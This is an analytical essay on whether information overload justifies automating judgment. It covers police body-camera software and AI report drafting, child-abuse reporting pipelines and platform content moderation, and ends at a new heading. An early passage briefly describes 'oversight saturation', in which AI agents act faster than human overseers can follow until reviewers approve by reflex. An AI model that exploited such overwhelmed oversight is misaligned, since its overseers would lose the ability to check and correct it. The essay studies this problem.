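# Information overload as a reason to automate judgment, in policing, content moderation and AI oversight

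## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Information overload occurs when a person or organisation receives more information than they can take in. People have complained of it since antiquity. Some also use it as a reason to hand decisions to machines, arguing that there is too much material for people to judge, so a machine must judge it. This claim, the necessity claim, appears in three fields. Police forces make it about seized phones, case documents and video from officers' body cameras. Online platforms make it about the posts, pictures and videos that moderators check against the platform's rules. AI developers make it about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can produce more work, or harder work, than their human overseers can follow.

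The economist Herbert Simon gave the idea its modern form in a 1971 essay, where he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of information overload*, 2015). His reasoning was that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) recounts Simon's example of a foreign ministry that replaced its slow teletypes with fast printers when dispatches fell behind, apparently without asking whether its officials could read the extra messages.

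Written out in full, the argument for automating judgment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The review load exceeds the capacity to review it.
2. Someone or something must judge all of the material.
3. Only a machine can do that.
4. The machine judges well enough.
5. So a machine should do the judging.

Public versions of the argument can be much shorter. In the UK government's announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, Al Murray, interim director of the national police AI centre PoliceAI, says that the scale of digital evidence "means we need modern solutions". He goes from premise 1 to something close to the conclusion without stating premises 2 to 4. Yet any of the four premises can be false while the others are true, and the conclusion can be wrong even if all four are true.

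### Load, capacity and coverage

Premise 1 is a matter of arithmetic, and Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives it a convenient form. The paper concerns patent offices, courts and academic peer review, but the formula fits any body that reviews things. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available in the same period. Proper review is possible only if

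V × L ≤ C

The product V × L is the review load, and C is the review capacity. Coverage is C / (V × L), the share of the load that capacity can meet.

Suppose a hypothetical platform receives 100,000 items a day, and a moderator needs two minutes to review each one. A moderator with six productive hours a day can review 180 items, so reviewing everything would take about 556 moderators. If the platform employs 50, they can review 9,000 items a day, or 9% of the total.

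The platform may not notice the violations it misses. Suppose one item in a hundred breaks the rules, and the moderators read 9,000 items at random and never make a mistake. They find 90 of the day's 1,000 violations. The other 910 stay up, and the platform's records contain only the 90. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume.

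The platform could instead ask its moderators to work faster. At one minute per item, it would need only 278 moderators, and its current 50 would reach 18% coverage without any new hires. Some evidence from patent offices suggests that having less time leads to worse decisions. Naito reports that when a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are on average less valid.

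So L is the number to question. V is usually countable and C can be worked out from the payroll, but L depends on a "required depth" that somebody has chosen, and anyone who wants to show that people cannot cope can set it high. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. Coverage figures can be rough too. Axios' *Chicago company Truleo uses AI to scan police bodycam footage* (2023) reports an estimate by Truleo, which sells AI for analysing police video, that under 0.01% of body-camera footage is typically examined by anyone. Michigan Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) makes a vaguer and probably safer claim, that nobody ever watches the vast majority of the millions of hours that American police record.

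### Four meanings of "infeasible"

People who call human review infeasible may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

People who cite information overload may mean that there are too many items to review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its task in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) as applying its rules across "billions of pieces of content". If a billion items needed review in a day at two minutes each, the work would occupy about 5.6 million moderators, and no company will hire that many. People could handle some other large workloads. Some fraud cases contain over four million documents, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*. If each document took a minute, 50 people could read four million in about 222 working days, though this would be costly and may be too slow for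 the trial.

People who cite information overload may mean that there is too little time before a decision is due. The UK government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, describes a kidnapping case in which AI got through 800 hours of footage in three hours. Watching it all in that time at normal speed would take 267 officers. If a victim is still missing, that is a very good reason to use the software. But the benefit the government reports is an early guilty plea, and 20 officers watching for a 40-hour week might have been enough for that.

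They may mean that the work is too difficult. Extra staff do not help in this case, because no amount of reading time would let a reviewer understand the work well enough to judge it, so L has no finite value in the formula. This worry arises mostly in AI oversight, and scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI, is meant to address it. High volume can also lead to work that is too difficult for the reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can keep up with. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work.

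Or they may mean that it is too expensive. The British government is putting £75 million over three years into PoliceAI and expects it to free the equivalent of 3,000 officers. In the disclosure announcement, policing minister Sarah Jones complains of officers "wasting thousands of hours" on phones, emails and cloud storage. These are respectable reasons, since an officer watching video could be doing other work. But they concern the best use of a budget, and a budget can change. The claim that the money is better spent elsewhere is weaker than the claim that a machine must do the work, and judging it requires knowing what the money would buy.

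### Where each premise can fail

Premise 1 can be false, or true only by choice, because the organisation that claims to be overloaded often sets its own capacity. *What next for police technology and ethics* (2020), a UK government blog post on a report about police analytics, describes forces using the tools to manage a growing volume of digital data "under significantly reduced resources". ITPro's *"Crucial" oversight needed for police AI use* covers a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, which also linked the spread of such tools partly to cuts and described officers battling "information overload". The data grew while the number of people to read it fell. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports a similar choice by Meta, which will cut back the outside firms that supply moderators and rely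 on AI instead. Meta handles so much content that premise 1 would hold even without the cut. For a police force with a few thousand hours of video, the staffing decision may determine whether the premise holds.

The argument assumes, in a way that is easy to miss, that everything must be judged. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that police submissions stressed the "general impossibility" of looking at the quantity of digital material now available. Even if the police are right, this matters only if they have to look at all of it, and in England and Wales they do not. Prosecutors there must disclose to the defence any material that might help it, but the law firm Kingsley Napley's *A new police approach is needed to tackle overwhelming delays* points out that the Attorney General's 2020 guidelines on disclosure relieve them of any duty to "comb through all the material". Prosecution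 guidance goes further and gives cases in which police need not take a complainant's phone at all, such as opportunistic sexual offences by strangers. Truleo's 0.01% figure depends on the same assumption, and is much less alarming if most hours of footage show an officer driving.

The premise is more convincing for platforms. A video of child abuse does harm whether or not anyone reports it, and a moderator who waits for complaints will act late. Police misconduct is similar when the people affected are unlikely to complain. In such cases, reviewing only what there is already a reason to check misses the material that matters.

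Premise 3, that only a machine can do the work, can fail in two ways. First, there may be other remedies, such as more staff, random samples, narrower searches and limits on what comes in. Naito replies that hiring may not keep up, because load can compound while headcount grows linearly. This is a serious objection where anyone can submit anything, but a weak one where the institution controls its own caseload. Second, the machine may not reduce people's workload. Simon argued in the 1971 essay that a new information-processing unit lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

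The invented platform shows how easily a system can break that rule. Suppose its software flags 10% of items for attention. That produces 10,000 hits a day, more than the 9,000 items that the 50 moderators can read. If hits are the awkward cases and take ten minutes each, the moderators can handle only 1,800 a day, so the software can flag at most 1.8% of all items before a new backlog forms. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) likewise concludes that when machines evaluate a much larger pool, demand for human review can rise even if only a small proportion of items needs a person. The paper presents this as a deduction rather than an established result, and adds that better automation could equally reduce demand.

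Whether a machine judges "well enough" depends on what it replaces. For the 91% of items that nobody on the invented platform reads, a mediocre machine may be better than no judgment. For the rest, the machine should be compared with human readers, who also make mistakes. *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a study of document review in American civil lawsuits, describes how adjudicators in a 2009 evaluation found "flagrant errors" in the labels that human reviewers had supplied. Advocates of automation, who had argued from the volume of documents, then added the argument that the people reading them were unreliable.

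That second case is a different argument. If a machine judges better than people do, that is a reason to use it even on ten items, whether or not people are overloaded. Meta relies on both arguments. It cites its billions of items, but it also promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems have consistently beaten its existing ones. It reports that in early tests AI caught over twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did while cutting mistakes by more than 60%. Those are the company's own figures, but they are the right kind of evidence for premise 4, and volume is not evidence for it at all. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a paper on automated analysis of images, video and audio, grants that there is too much online content for people to evaluate, but still warns that poor measures of accuracy lead people to rely too much on the tools. A low error rate may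 not be enough either. Naito argues that where a single error does grave harm, the absolute number of failures is what counts, and a machine that errs half as often on three times the volume makes 50% more errors.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, that nothing of value is lost when a machine judges. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) sets two conditions for letting AI judge scientific papers: authors must not be able to game it, and it must preserve a diversity of opinion among reviews. The paper says that meeting both would still not be enough, because the system might fail in other ways. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) describe one such way, which is that automated decisions rely on what can be quantified and neglect the rest, so the machine may make a different decision from the one people used to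 make. A slightly different decision made today is sometimes better than the right one never made, but that has to be argued for each case, and a large backlog is not enough to establish it.

### Sorting and deciding

"Judging" can mean sorting, which is choosing what a person looks at, or deciding, which is settling what happens to an item or a person. If software on the invented platform ranks the day's 100,000 items and sends the 9,000 most suspicious to the moderators, it sorts. The staff can handle that many, and a person still makes every removal. If the software takes posts down by itself, it decides. Overload is a strong argument for sorting. People often use it to argue for deciding as well, but that also assumes that even after sorting, there are more items than people can read, and that the machine is right about individual cases, not merely good at ranking. The first assumption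 may well be true on the largest platforms.

Sorting can also do harm. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, notes that the system makes two decisions before the moderator does. It chooses which posts to flag, and which of those to remove at once or pass on. No person judges a post that the system never flags, so the sorting alone determines what happens to it. Clyde also doubts that people can make up for this at the end of the process. If there were enough reviewers to stand behind every decision as their own, the automation would be unnecessary. Having too few is likely to lead to nominal review, in which a person signs off without the time, information or power to change the outcome.

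Official statements tend to promise that software will sort material and people will make the decisions. Meta says that people will keep the most complex, high-impact decisions, including the final word on appeals against disabled accounts, which leaves many ordinary removals to the software. Murray, quoted more fully in Computer Weekly, says that AI will free officers for "the professional judgement that technology can never replace". PoliceAI's first pilots, in up to ten forces, are to help officers "triage, disclose and summarise" digital evidence. Triage is sorting, but choosing what to disclose to the defence is a decision, and an officer who makes it from a machine's summary has judged only what the summary includes. Whether these tools only sort evidence or also end up making decisions will depend on how often officers open the original files.

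## How have police used the argument, and did automation relieve the load?

Police officers seldom open the original video files from their own body cameras, which make up a very large class of evidence. American departments began buying the cameras in earnest after an officer killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man, in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Police leaders promised that the video would build public trust, and it was also meant to help supervisors spot troublesome officers before someone died. But departments mostly just stored the video. ProPublica reports that Axon, the largest American supplier of police cameras and of storage for their footage, held about 6 terabytes in 2016 and over 100 petabytes by early 2024, nearly 17,000 times as much. Los Angeles officers recorded about 8,000 interactions a day in 2023.

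ProPublica estimates that 100 petabytes could hold more than 5,000 years of high-definition video. About 29,000 people could watch it all in a year if each watched for six hours a day, 250 days a year. But each department has only its own footage to review. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* reports that the police chief in Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, who has only 14 officers, still finds the video overwhelming. His department's required spot checks cover about 1% of the video it stores. That share probably depends as much on the rule about how much to check as on the hours a supervisor has.

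### Software that searches the footage

Truleo, the company behind the 0.01% estimate, offers to increase coverage without new staff. Its software analyzes only the audio. According to MIT Technology Review, programs of this kind use speech recognition to produce a rough transcript, correct it with other language software, and search it for keywords and patterns. Supervisors choose what to flag from a list that includes profanity, interrupting a member of the public, using force and muting the camera. They get an email or a notification when the software finds a match, and can then watch the footage. In Castle Shannon, the email arrives at six every evening.

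Truleo's software searches all the transcripts, and a supervisor watches the footage it flags. This is a cheap way to sort footage, at around $50,000 a year, but some customers describe it as more than sorting. The police in Paterson, New Jersey, whose department the state took over in 2023 after officers killed a man in a mental health crisis, said that Truleo would let them "review 100% of body worn camera footage". The software may find little if an officer uses force without anyone speaking, and it finds nothing if the camera was off.

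Still, searching the transcripts can turn up things that nobody would otherwise have seen. Truleo flagged footage of a Seattle officer mocking a woman's death. Defence lawyers use similar software, sometimes against the police. In Wisconsin, the lawyer Jessa Nicholson Goetz received 40 hours of police video before a sexual assault trial and ran it through JusticeText. In the transcripts she found the lead investigator telling a prosecution witness that he was being vague because he did not want the conversation on record. The judge dismissed the case. Human review was possible, since one person could have watched the video in a working week, but many public defenders have dozens of clients and cannot spare that time.

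It is unclear how much Truleo misses. MIT Technology Review found no completed evaluation by outsiders, only the company's own studies, in one of which it credits the software with a 36% fall in uses of force in Alameda, California. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI for police video, mentions a system for analysing camera audio that two US departments used routinely although nobody had assessed its accuracy. The system's recall, the share of relevant incidents it finds, is therefore unknown.

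Even when the software found an incident, the department might not act on it, for reasons that more reviewers would not have fixed. Seattle and Vallejo, California, both cancelled their Truleo contracts after police unions objected. The Vallejo officers complained of inaccuracies and labour violations, and the dispute hastened the departure of the chief who had brought the software in. Their union president also disliked the attempt to fix poor pay and understaffing with software, which is a fair objection to many claims that automation is necessary. According to ProPublica, the vast majority of Truleo's customers will not publish what it finds, under pressure from unions and from their own managers. When MIT Technology Review asked whether departments tell the public about incidents that Truleo uncovers, co-founder Anthony Tassone replied, "We have no idea what happens downstream from our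 technology." Philadelphia's police have a policy against disciplining officers on the basis of spot checks of video, which their union pushed for.

A laboratory at Washington State University divides the work differently. About 50 student reviewers watch the video and note details such as whether an officer gave a reason for a stop, who interrupted whom, and how agitated each person was. Software then searches for links between those details and how the encounter ended. ProPublica reports that the lab examined more than 30,000 hours of footage in seven years, and that it charges the police nothing. That averages less than two hours of footage a week for each of 50 reviewers, though noting the details must take longer than watching. The lab found that encounters are more likely to end without violence if officers explain what is happening, do not interrupt, and make clear that the camera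 is on.

The lab shows that a department can learn from its footage without reviewing all of it. It does not show that people could watch everything, since thirty thousand hours is under 0.1% of what Axon's archive could hold. A sample is enough to find out how stops tend to go wrong, though it will probably miss a particular assault that nobody has reported. The lab's findings, like Truleo's, are subject to secrecy. Police in Pullman, Washington, cited the lab's analysis of 4,600 hours to claim that they use no more force against minority suspects than against others, but gave no details of the study.

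The startup Longeye now makes detectives a similar offer about their case evidence. Its software searches jail phone calls, interviews and police footage for passages such as confessions, and 12 agencies are testing it, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing*. Longeye's chief executive says about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect. That is a vendor's figure, but his advice to customers is sound. He tells them to use the software to find the relevant moment in the evidence, and to take that moment to court.

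### Drafting reports

Police produce their own paperwork. Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report, which the officer corrects and signs. The argument for it is that departments are short of officers. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, told shareholders that many departments are 15% to 20% below their target numbers, and that freeing a fifth or a quarter of each officer's day would be almost like enlarging the force by 20%, according to KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*. East Palo Alto, California, had 36 posts for sworn officers and eight vacancies, and was paying about $40,000 a year for the software.

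Departments report large time savings, but the figures vary even for a single department. Axon advertised a saving of 82%, which Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* traces to the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. KQED gives Fort Collins' averages as eight minutes with the software and 23 without, a saving of 65%, while Axon (2025) puts it at 67%. In Campbell, California, officers said that Draft One saved them about 50 hours in the first month. Axon reports 2.2 million minutes saved over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each, but it surveys users on whether they saved time.

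Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man’s Hand*, timed the reports instead. They ran a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter is a lieutenant. They preregistered the trial, setting down their hypothesis and methods before collecting data. Of 85 patrol officers, 42 used Draft One and 43 wrote reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each report, which gave the researchers 755 durations. Their model allowed for consistent differences in speed between officers.

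They found no significant saving. The table gives their estimates, with 95% ranges worked out from the standard errors they report.

| Reports included | Number | Average minutes without AI | Change with AI, in minutes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

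The first row, which was the preregistered test, is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Its range runs from a saving of well over an hour to a substantial loss. Adams and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that durations would have a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, but it was over 500, probably because the clock kept running when an officer opened a report, went out on a call and finished it much later. Without those extreme cases, the ranges narrow and the apparent saving disappears. Excluding long reports could hide a saving among them, but the researchers also analysed all 755 reports on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the extremes. That analysis found a saving of about 2%, with a range of roughly 20% in either direction. So Draft One may have saved or added a little time, but it did not halve the work in Manchester.

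Adams and colleagues offer two explanations. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so the draft replaced less typing than one might expect. The narrative is also only part of a report, since officers have to enter every witness, suspect and item of property separately. The study covers one department over a short period, during which all the shift commanders changed and an officer was involved in a shooting. Adams warned KQED against giving the study too much weight.

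The trial is also a reason to distrust surveys. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same department's officers after the trial, and 48% of those who had used the software reported saving time. Users' views on its speed did not differ significantly from those of officers who had not used it. Supervisors thought the reports had improved, but whether AI drafts are better is a separate question from whether they are faster.

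Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and dropped it. According to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy chief said that checking the drafts cut into the time saved by generating them. Officers also had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud, because the software works from the audio. Draft One reduced the officers' writing but gave them a new review load.

An officer can get that time back by checking less carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, then becomes a practical danger, because an officer who skims the draft and signs it will look efficient. As a partial test, Axon lets departments set Draft One to insert nonsensical statements and see whether officers catch them. Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) reports that Smith admitted most agencies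 said they would not use it. A department that reports large savings without such a test cannot easily tell whether its officers are writing faster or checking less carefully.

Later evidence has not supported the claims either. ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, cites a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, and says that no independent evaluation supports what vendors tell police departments. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an experiment with essay writers rather than police, participants took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only around 7.5% sooner, because they spent time weighing its suggestions. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, December 2026) summarizes the studies as finding no time saved, and errors even when officers review the drafts. Models have improved a great deal since the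 Manchester trial, which used GPT-4, and better drafts might need less correction, but officers would still have to do the data entry and read any report they must swear to.

Departments have kept adopting the software anyway. *This is herculean* (Baig, 2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police are piloting Draft One in Alberta and British Columbia for everything from traffic tickets to serious offences, though not for major crimes such as murder. San Francisco has a pilot for citations and lower-level cases. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found a small but growing number of departments in that state using AI for reports. In October 2026, *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026) still gave staff shortages as the reason, and Axon was still claiming to cut writing time in half.

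### Automated reports of child abuse

Some of the load on the police comes from other organisations' software. US law requires online companies to report any child sexual abuse material, or attempts to entice or traffic children, that they become aware of. The reports go to the CyberTipline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes them available to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million files. The public sent about 170,000 of the reports and companies sent the rest, many after automated scanning.

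These totals are a poor guide to how much work there is. The campaign group Fight the New Drug cites NCMEC's counts of 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of that 43% drop came from bundling, in which a company groups copies of a viral picture or video into one report. Changes in the law can also raise the numbers. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rising from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made such reports compulsory. Most of the load does not fall on American police, because 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States, but about 1.9 million led to a particular US state, or some 5,200 a day.

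Software that recognises duplicate files clearly reduces this work. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Once an NCMEC analyst has labelled a file, the software identifies later copies by a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and applies the analyst's label, so staff need not view the same abuse again.

Investigators mostly complain about new hits that contain too little information. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, report that state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", and that a Meta executive blamed federal reporting law for the excess. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies, including that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child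 exploitation and that police could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback.

In a letter to the committee's chairman, Meta (2026) disputed NCMEC's account of its reporting but conceded some of the problems. When it expanded automated scanning on Instagram in mid-2025, it sent police many duplicate reports. It had also been reporting users who said they were adults but whom its software classified as children, without explaining why, and police said these reports contained too little information to obtain a warrant. Meta attributed some of the excess reports to a coding error at NCMEC, which had sent low-priority reports directly to the police task forces that handle these cases. It said that fixing the error cut the number of reports the task forces received that did not involve abuse images by about 45%. Anyone counting the backlog before the fix would have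 overestimated how many reports needed an investigator.

Amazon's case is the most extreme. The company scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train AI models, and its software reported 1,098,047 of them as possible child abuse material. Amazon (2026) told the committee that people later reviewed these hits and confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives. The software was wrong about only a tiny fraction of the items, but real abuse material was far rarer still, so almost every hit was a mistake. Police could not have used even the correct reports, because they contained no location or suspect information.

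Amazon could have had people check hits from the start, as it later did. At one minute per hit, about a dozen people could check a million hits in a year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* records that by August 2026 Amazon had people confirm hits from the public web before reporting them, and that NCMEC considered all eight companies' reports much improved. Human checking can also matter legally, because US courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file that no employee has viewed.

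Scanning also finds abuse that would otherwise stay hidden. In 2025 NCMEC combined companies' alerts with its own systems and manual review, and passed on more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 800 reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. When EU law stopped companies from scanning voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until legislators restored the permission, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Some of the lost reports were surely duplicates or mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how many children the police failed to find. But few victims report the abuse themselves; about 5,700 of the 21.3 million reports in 2025 came directly from a victim.

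## What happened when online platforms replaced moderators with software?

The companies that send most of these reports use similar software to enforce their own rules on everything from nudity to scams. They have the strongest case that automation is necessary, because nobody seriously disputes the volume. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Even 200 billion would be more than two billion a day, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 12 million moderators. Meta's combined safety and security team has 40,000 people, according to Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025).

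Harmful content can also spread faster than human moderators can review it. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Only a few hundred people saw the original, but Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach report in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that users uploaded versions of it at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, or about 17 times a second. Facebook's software blocked about 1.2 million of these uploads before they appeared.

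Moderation is also hard on the people who do it. Blackwell describes moderators who review hundreds of items a day for low wages, with constant exposure to objectionable material. In a talk published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies, adds that the work is boring, since most of what moderators see is harmless. People on Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed for about nine months on average. These conditions are a good reason to automate some of the work, but like a machine's greater accuracy, they are unrelated to overload.

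### Was the scale a choice?

In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, objects that the enormous size of the platforms has made automation look "desirable, even inevitable". He argues that even if software could moderate effectively, it is not clear that it should.

Other critics add that platforms chose to become so large. Blackwell, who ran workshops with 33 moderation professionals, argues that the pursuit of rapid growth and chronic underinvestment in safety undermine moderation. Hasinoff and Schneider (2022) argue in *From Scalability to Subsidiarity in Addressing Online Harm* that large platforms favour automation and uniform rules because they aim to grow without changing form. Gillespie (2018) recounts in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* that 150 of Facebook's 850 employees moderated content by hand in 2009. As the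 company grew, it moved much of the work to outside contractors.

This history is relevant to who should be held responsible for the overload, but it helps much less in deciding how to handle new posts. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, blames Meta's problems on its own decisions to grow but concedes that the world is now stuck with the result. If Facebook had switched off its moderation software on the day of the Christchurch attack, another 1.2 million copies of the attack video would have appeared, whoever was to blame for Facebook's size.

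Gillespie's other point, that accurate automation may still be undesirable, holds despite this objection. He argued in 2018 that moderators make judgments of value and offence, on which communities differ, so there is often no right answer for software to find. But when a large platform doesn't automate these decisions, it rarely has a community discuss them. By Gillespie's own account, contractors had seconds for each complaint and usually saw the post without its context. Willner thinks the debate about values is mostly a distraction. He says that when Facebook got into trouble over breastfeeding photos, the company's problem was making thousands of decisions consistently, and that whether mothers should be able to post the photos was not a very interesting question.

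Both are right, but about different posts. Using software to apply a contested rule to a political slogan settles a question people still disagree about, while using it to remove another copy of a scam that has been posted thousands of times does not.

### Matching and classifying

Automated moderation includes two techniques that differ greatly in reliability. Matching checks whether a file is a copy of one that people have already judged, while classifying estimates whether a file that nobody has judged breaks a rule.

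Matching relies on hashes, the digital fingerprints that NCMEC uses to recognise duplicates. Gorwa and colleagues explain that ordinary cryptographic hashes are of little use here because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different hash. Anyone could evade the check by adding a border. Perceptual hashes instead record features that people would notice, such as the corners of shapes in a picture or the frequencies in a recording over time. Similar files have similar hashes, and the software treats two files as the same if their hashes are close enough. Within hours of the Christchurch attack, Facebook had added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to a database it shares with other companies, but roughly 300,000 uploads still got past its software that day.

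To build a classifier, a company has people label many examples as, say, offensive or not offensive. A program finds statistical patterns in the examples and uses them to score new posts. Willner points out that such a program only predicts what a moderator would have said, so it reproduces the moderators' mistakes and disagreements. It also lacks information that the rule may depend on. For example, if a platform lets people reclaim a slur used against their own group, applying the rule requires knowing who is speaking and to whom.

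Matching is far more reliable than classification because a person has already made the hard judgment and the software only has to recognise the file. But if the software accepts loose matches, it will block harmless files, and Gorwa and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter a banned image so that its hash matches that of a harmless one, such as a company logo. A wrong label in the database affects every later copy of the file, but people only have to find and correct it once, whereas a classifier makes a new prediction about every post.

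### Why rare violations produce so many false hits

Suppose users publish a billion posts, 1% of which break the rules, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post. It sorts them as follows.

| Posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| Harmless | 49.5 million | 940.5 million | 990 million |
| Total | 59 million | 941 million | 1 billion |

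The classifier finds 95% of the violations (its recall), but only 16% of the posts it flags are violations (its precision). Of its 59 million hits, 49.5 million are false positives. Precision is low because harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to one, and a similar imbalance was the cause in Amazon's scan.

Whether this is a bad result depends on how the platform uses the hits. About one in six hits is a violation, compared with one in a hundred posts chosen at random, so the classifier is very useful for sorting. If it removes posts automatically, it deletes about five harmless ones for every violation. Even if it only sorts posts for human review, reading 59 million hits at two minutes each would take about 328,000 moderators a full working day.

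Gillespie cites an early nudity detector with 94% accuracy that wrongly flagged 5% of images without nudity. He also quotes a Twitter executive whose 2014 figures implied about 500 million tweets a day, of which perhaps 5,000 posed any risk. With the same 5% false-positive rate, a detector would have wrongly flagged about 25 million tweets a day to find at most 5,000 risky ones.

Platforms can reduce false hits by raising the score at which the software acts. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60% of the violations in the table but wrongly flags just one harmless post in 2,000. The software then makes 6 million correct removals and 495,000 wrong ones, a precision of 92%, and leaves 4 million violations up. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes platforms using software to remove the hate speech posts it scores highest and send less certain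 cases to people. A company's claim that its software is "99% accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to, since a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the billion posts above.

An average can also hide very poor results for one group of users. According to Kayyali, documents leaked from Facebook in 2020 stated that its algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". The wording is ambiguous, but presumably means that about three in four deletions of Arabic content were wrong.

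### YouTube without its moderators

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to check. In March 2020 the company began sending its reviewers home because of Covid-19, and its review capacity fell sharply. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have limited enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. It chose instead to let the software remove many videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some of them would not break its rules.

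The table compares the quarters before and after the change with a later quarter. The 2020 counts are YouTube's, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The later counts come from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Quarter | Removals | Appeals | Reinstatements | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstatements as a share of removals |
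|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% | 0.8% |

Removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. People appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and half of those appeals succeeded. This doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong, because people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't.

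But 1.4% is surely too low an estimate of the error rate. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so many owners may not have noticed or cared. YouTube also mostly did not issue strikes, its formal penalties, for removals that no person had reviewed, which gave owners less reason to appeal. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software each quarter. If the software removed even a modest share of such videos in the spring of 2020, wrongful removals far outnumbered the 161,000 that YouTube reversed.

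YouTube chose to accept more errors where it thought missing a harmful video would be worst. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled, and they included dares and other innocent videos. But about two-thirds of all the videos removed had ten views or fewer, so when the software was right, it often removed a harmful video before many people had seen it.

By September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Tubefilter (2020) quotes YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, as saying machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". In the later quarter in the table, 15% of appeals succeeded, a smaller share than before the pandemic, though people appealed against a larger share of removals. Better software, more reviewers or stricter decisions on appeal could explain the lower success rate. YouTube still sends every appeal to a person.

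### Meta's language models

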